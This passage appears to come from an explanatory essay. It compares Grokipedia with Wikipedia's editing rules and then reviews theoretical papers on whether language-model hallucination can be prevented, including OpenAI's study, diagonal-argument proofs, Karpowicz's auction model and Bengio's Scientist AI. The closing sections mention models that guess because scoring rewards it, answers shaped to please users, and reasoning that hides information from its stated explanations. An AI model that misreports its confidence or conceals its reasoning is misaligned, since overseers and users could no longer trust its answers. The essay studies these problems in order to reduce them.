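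These numbers are invented, and xAI has published no real ones. It doesn't disclose Grok's training data either, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done the retraining. Wikipedia's article about Adair had about 700 words and no errors, while Grokipedia's rewrite had 5,600 words and 32 errors, seven of them apparently invented. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Both Grokipedia entries were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Adair could judge the facts better than most readers, but he checked only entries about himself.

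The competition may also have helped Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, cited by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that people edited a page more after Grokipedia published its own version, especially if the two versions differed.

### Three ways to change an entry

Grokipedia's owner can change every article in a day or, as in April, stop all changes without explanation. This control means one set of instructions can apply to the whole site, but a reader who thinks Grok rejected a good correction has no independent editor to appeal to.

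Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, anyone else can undo the edit, and the full history is public. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe three rules: editors may not publish their own research, readers must be able to trace information to a published source, and the source must be reliable. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* lists further controls, including alerts when a page changes, protection for controversial pages, and administrators who can block editors.

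Wikipedia's editors still have authority under these rules because they decide which sources are reliable. Persistent editors can also gain influence, which was part of Sacks's complaint, but Grokipedia has not avoided this, since 13 people submitted 42.6% of its human suggestions. The difference is that outsiders can follow and join arguments on Wikipedia, though they may lose them.

Scientific review starts with new evidence, which Wikipedia's editors are not allowed to supply themselves. Researchers submit a paper to a journal, specialists look for faults, and other teams try to repeat the result. Reviewers know the subject, but they can share their field's mistaken beliefs, and it may take years of further trials to change their minds.

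### The bacterium that caused ulcers

In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and many thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and another doctor, Barry Marshall, found them in most of the ulcer patients they examined and proposed that the bacteria caused ulcers. Many specialists dismissed the idea.

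In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, and his stomach became inflamed. This showed that the bacteria could infect a healthy person, but he did not get an ulcer. Stronger evidence came from trials in which ulcers returned much less often after drugs had cleared the infection. In 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize.

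A truth layer built from the textbooks of 1980 would have blocked the correct explanation, and would still block it today if nobody could revise the layer. Musk hopes to put copies of Grokipedia "etched in a stable oxide" in orbit and on the Moon and Mars, where any error would be just as hard to correct.

Wikipedia did not exist in 1983, but its present rules would have kept the theory out until a reliable source published it, and editors would then probably have presented it as a minority view for several years. A company could have adopted the theory at once, but before the trials it would have been betting on two doctors against most of their profession.

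Such bets can go badly. In 1987 the biologist Peter Duesberg, also a qualified scientist opposing a consensus, argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. Later evidence went against him, including the success by 1996 of drug combinations that suppress the virus. Even so, the South African government under Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999, took such doubts seriously and delayed treatment, and many people died. Neither a rule that admitted every qualified dissenter nor one that always followed the majority would have distinguished Marshall from Duesberg.

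The results of later studies separated them, so a layer needs a rule about which results are enough to change an entry and who judges them. Until those results arrive, the layer can record the dispute. "In 1985 most specialists blamed acid, and Marshall and Warren blamed a bacterium" was true then and is still true. Revisable credibility scores, like the ratchet's, could do something similar with numbers. But a patient in 1985 who asked whether to take antibiotics needed more than a description of the dispute, and the layer could not yet have given a well-supported answer.

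## What learning theory proves about preventing hallucination

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what a program can learn from examples and how many mistakes it must make. People cite its theorems both to show that hallucination can never be completely eliminated and to show that it can be. Most of these theorems can be true at the same time because they define hallucination differently and make different assumptions.

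### Writing valid text and recognising it

OpenAI's 2025 study by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang is about base models, which are language models straight after pretraining. Its main theorem links generating text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Half the texts in the judging test are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are random errors. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are V possible valid texts and E possible errors, the researchers count the model's verdict as "valid" when the probability is above 1/E and as "error" otherwise. They proved that:

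error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and it is usually small after pretraining.

A model can fail the judging test in two ways, and both lead it to write errors. If it gives an error a high probability, it will often write that error. If it gives many valid texts a low probability and is well calibrated, low-probability texts must also make up a similar share of its own writing. Valid texts are too few to fill that share, so errors make up most of it.

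Suppose the only possible texts are the 365 statements that give a date for one stranger's birthday. One is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it judges all of them to be errors. It is wrong about the valid half of the test, so its error rate in judging is 50%. In this case δ is zero, and the theorem gives:

2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

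A model that picks a date at random is in fact wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, OpenAI's researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two people who are each mentioned only once, in an obituary. Two of the ten sentences give a birthday that appears only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday will belong to someone new.

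Let s be this share, N the number of training examples and E the number of wrong answers to each question. For facts without a pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, a share of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the result is:

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. For large datasets this minimum is close to the best possible, because there is a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly higher than s.

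The theorem assumes that every training sentence is true. Musk's plan to retrain Grok on a corrected encyclopedia would therefore leave these errors in the base model even if the encyclopedia contained no mistakes. A filter on finished answers could still catch them, since the theorem covers only the base model's output.

Some errors don't involve rare facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. A small counting program would prevent this kind of error without any store of facts.

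### Calibration and abstention

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI's δ is a weaker measure of calibration. It compares the share of training texts that the model gives a probability above 1/E with the share of the model's own texts above that level. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because the model could predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities above 1/E up or down if the two shares differed.

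When facts have no pattern, a model can avoid errors only by being badly calibrated. Suppose 90% of the questions in the training data come with an answer and 10% with "I don't know". A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Refusals make up 100% of its output but only 10% of the training responses, so its miscalibration, δ, is 0.9, and the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

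"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. It gives the example of a system that avoids hallucination by using a database and a calculator. The system answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

This very simple truth layer gives up most of what people use chatbots for. It could not write a letter, summarise a contract or answer a question about gold that nobody had entered. If a user worded a stored question differently, the system would have to refuse or use software to match the wording, which could make mistakes. Less restricted systems face a similar trade-off. Work by Kalavasis, Kleinberg and others shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text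 or miss part of the range of valid text.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but OpenAI's researchers argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

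They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has an expected score above zero only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

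On OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results, the change would put gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half the questions, ahead of o4-mini, which almost never declined. Their scores per 100 questions would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 24 |
| 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| 3 points | −56 | −201 |

With either penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. But these models were not told about a penalty, and they might have declined more questions if they had been. Newer models may also do better.

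The same problem affects systems with a truth layer. If a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Amazon's "soundness" measure has the opposite fault, because it counts every refusal as a success. A fair comparison would report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### A set of answers built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. A model is computable if a computer program can produce its outputs. In the paper's formal world, each input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it gets at least one input wrong at every stage of its training.

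Their proof is a diagonal argument. It lists all the models in a class and all possible inputs, then chooses correct answers that differ from the first model's answer to the first input, the second model's answer to the second input, and so on. A small example with three models shows how this works:

| | 2 + 2 | Capital of France | Rings of Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | Paris | none |
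| Model B | 4 | **Paris** | two |
| Model C | 5 | Lyon | **none** |
| "Correct" answers | 5 | Lyon | two |

Each model is wrong about at least the answer in bold. In a variant of the proof, the correct answer to the nth input differs from the answers of the first n models in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

The example had to make 2 + 2 equal 5 to make model A wrong. The theorem shows that any model would fail to match some possible set of correct answers, but not that the answers to people's real questions form such a set. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, so hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. However, the correct answers in arithmetic don't depend on which calculator someone builds.

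Their examples of hard problems are more practical. There are more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 letters that use only a and b, so no model that has to answer quickly can list them all. Presburger arithmetic, which leaves out multiplication, has a complete set of axioms, but deciding a statement of length n can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a positive constant. A truth layer for Presburger arithmetic could therefore be complete and still have to abstain because it ran out of time.

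Xu and colleagues also describe two ways around their theorem. One is for the model never to answer, so that it can't hallucinate. The other is to give the model information about the correct answers through a knowledge base or programmed rules, which they say makes the theorem "inapplicable". They think such aids may work but say it is an open question whether they can scale to real tasks. They also conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking itself, which is an argument for an outside checker.

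### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument. They prove that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which every computable program that turns text into text makes infinitely many errors. A language model combined with a fixed truth layer is also such a program, so this result still applies to it.

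They object that the number of possible errors matters less than how often they happen. Suppose half of the questions people asked were one character long, a quarter were two characters, an eighth were three, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 characters, but they would make up less than one in a million of those asked. A program that got all of these wrong and the rest right would almost never make an error in use.

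Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, for any set of acceptable answers, enough correct training examples can make the probability of hallucination as low as anyone likes. Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. It may need an enormous number of examples. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 8 × 10²² possible strings as long as "what is language". Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about how language works, though they do not recommend the memorizer for real use.

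They conclude that people should blame a chatbot's hallucinations on its data or its algorithm, not on the diagonal argument. That seems right, but it doesn't offer a practical cure, because nobody has correct examples covering nearly every question users will ask. They also concede that some uses may not tolerate even rare errors. Much like the database in OpenAI's counterexample, the memorizer looks up stored answers and gives no useful reply to anything else.

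### Karpowicz's auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks whether a model can combine the partial knowledge of its components without distorting it. The paper, which Karpowicz has since revised, treats the components as bidders in an auction, competing to influence the answer. An ideal auction would have four properties:

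- No component gains by misrepresenting its knowledge.
- The components' contributions balance to zero, so that combining them creates no extra confidence.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The result is the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no auction can have all four when the components contest a fact, meaning that they all hold it and compete to assert it. The proof assumes that the components' knowledge is independent and that each one weighs the value of an answer against a kind of payment for its influence. If they contest no facts, the obstacle disappears. Karpowicz does not claim that every model must fail or that models must fail on every question.

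Two further proofs concern probabilities. Suppose two components each give "fox" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20% as the next word. Models of the type Karpowicz analyses combine them by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling:

0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

The combined answer is more confident than either component. The 94% is correct if the components have independent evidence and both words were equally likely beforehand, but if both components rely on the same evidence, the confidence should have stayed at 80%. The calculation alone cannot show which is the case. Karpowicz accepts that this excess confidence does not prove the answer false, and that dividing the model into components differently changes the excess but not the output.

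It is also unclear why anyone would want all four properties. Another theorem in the paper shows that reasoning must break the balance rule if it makes significant new content available, so Karpowicz rejects strict balance as a safety measure. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model has information about the talks but not their outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it does not know the result. Karpowicz counts this answer as truthful but possibly unsatisfying, though it is a good answer for someone who mainly wants to prevent fabrication.

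The more useful result for a truth layer is that a program can, under certain conditions, check whether an answer stays within what a body of human-approved evidence implies, but no check inside the model can guarantee in every case that the answer is true. An answer can be false even when the evidence supports it, as EG-VAR's certified answers about Italy's economy were, and a true answer can lack support. Karpowicz also cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that a program cannot learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, such as a store of true statements, but can if experts also supply labelled errors.

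Karpowicz leaves experimental tests of the theorems to later work, so it is still an assumption that the components of real models behave like the bidders in the auction.

### Scientist AI: probabilities in place of fixed facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having lasting goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the theory of its main part, the Predictor. A typical truth layer treats each entry as true, whereas the Predictor estimates how probable a statement is given all the data. The system would work in three stages:

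1. Software sorts the sources. It records most text as claims, with the author and date. "Grokipedia stated that Nuseir Yassin had divorced" is true even though he never married. The software records as facts only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements.
2. The Predictor estimates the probability that a claim is true. A component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess.
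3. Other software releases the estimate or withholds it, for example if the Predictor judges that releasing it could cause serious harm.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 10% of men like Yassin have divorced, and an encyclopedia reports a divorce for 80% of those who have and 2% of those who have not. After one report, the probability that he divorced is:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

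A second, independent report would raise the probability to over 99%. If the second website had copied the first, the probability should stay at 82%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the method could keep a copied error from looking better supported, provided the system detects the copying.

The records of claims resemble Neurath's protocol sentences, which also name the observer. The Predictor would compare competing theories by how well they fit the direct observations, without having to accept a scientific consensus. In 1985, it could have given the bacterial theory of ulcers some probability, then raised that probability as trial results arrived. The ratchet's credibility scores have a similar purpose.

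Asked about a stranger's birthday, a calibrated Predictor can avoid making a false statement by giving each date a probability of about 1/365. A chatbot with the same information that has to name a date will almost certainly be wrong. But users often want a plain answer, so someone has to decide how probable a claim must be before the system states it. If a perfectly calibrated system released only claims with a probability of at least 95%, up to one in 20 of them could still be false.

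The Predictor's training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. This rules out training it to please users, which Bengio and colleagues see as a source of misleading answers. They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm despite the safety check:

chance ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group that performs equally well on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but have not measured them in a working system.

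The evidence so far consists of proofs and arguments, and the sorting software exists only as a list of requirements. The accuracy results assume that data and computing power can grow without limit, but exact calculations of this kind are usually impossible in practice. Bengio and colleagues plan to handle the remaining error with safety margins and abstention.

One objection Bengio and colleagues discuss is that the Predictor might learn what people write without learning to judge whether it is true, because nearly all training text outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims. They address this by having the Explainer consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever someone asserts X. They expect true statements to explain many sources at once, but acknowledge that this still needs testing. Another objection is that the Predictor's internal calculations might contain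 information that its stated reasons leave out. They think their design reduces this problem without fully solving it.

The sorting rule also leaves a small fixed layer, since the system treats direct measurements as facts. Neurath's objection applies to that layer. If a faulty thermometer shows 40 degrees, "the thermometer showed 40" is true but "the temperature was 40" is false, and someone has to decide which of the two the software records.

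Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" if its predictions follow the data and are not aimed at influencing anyone. They accept that an honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data or starts from bad assumptions.
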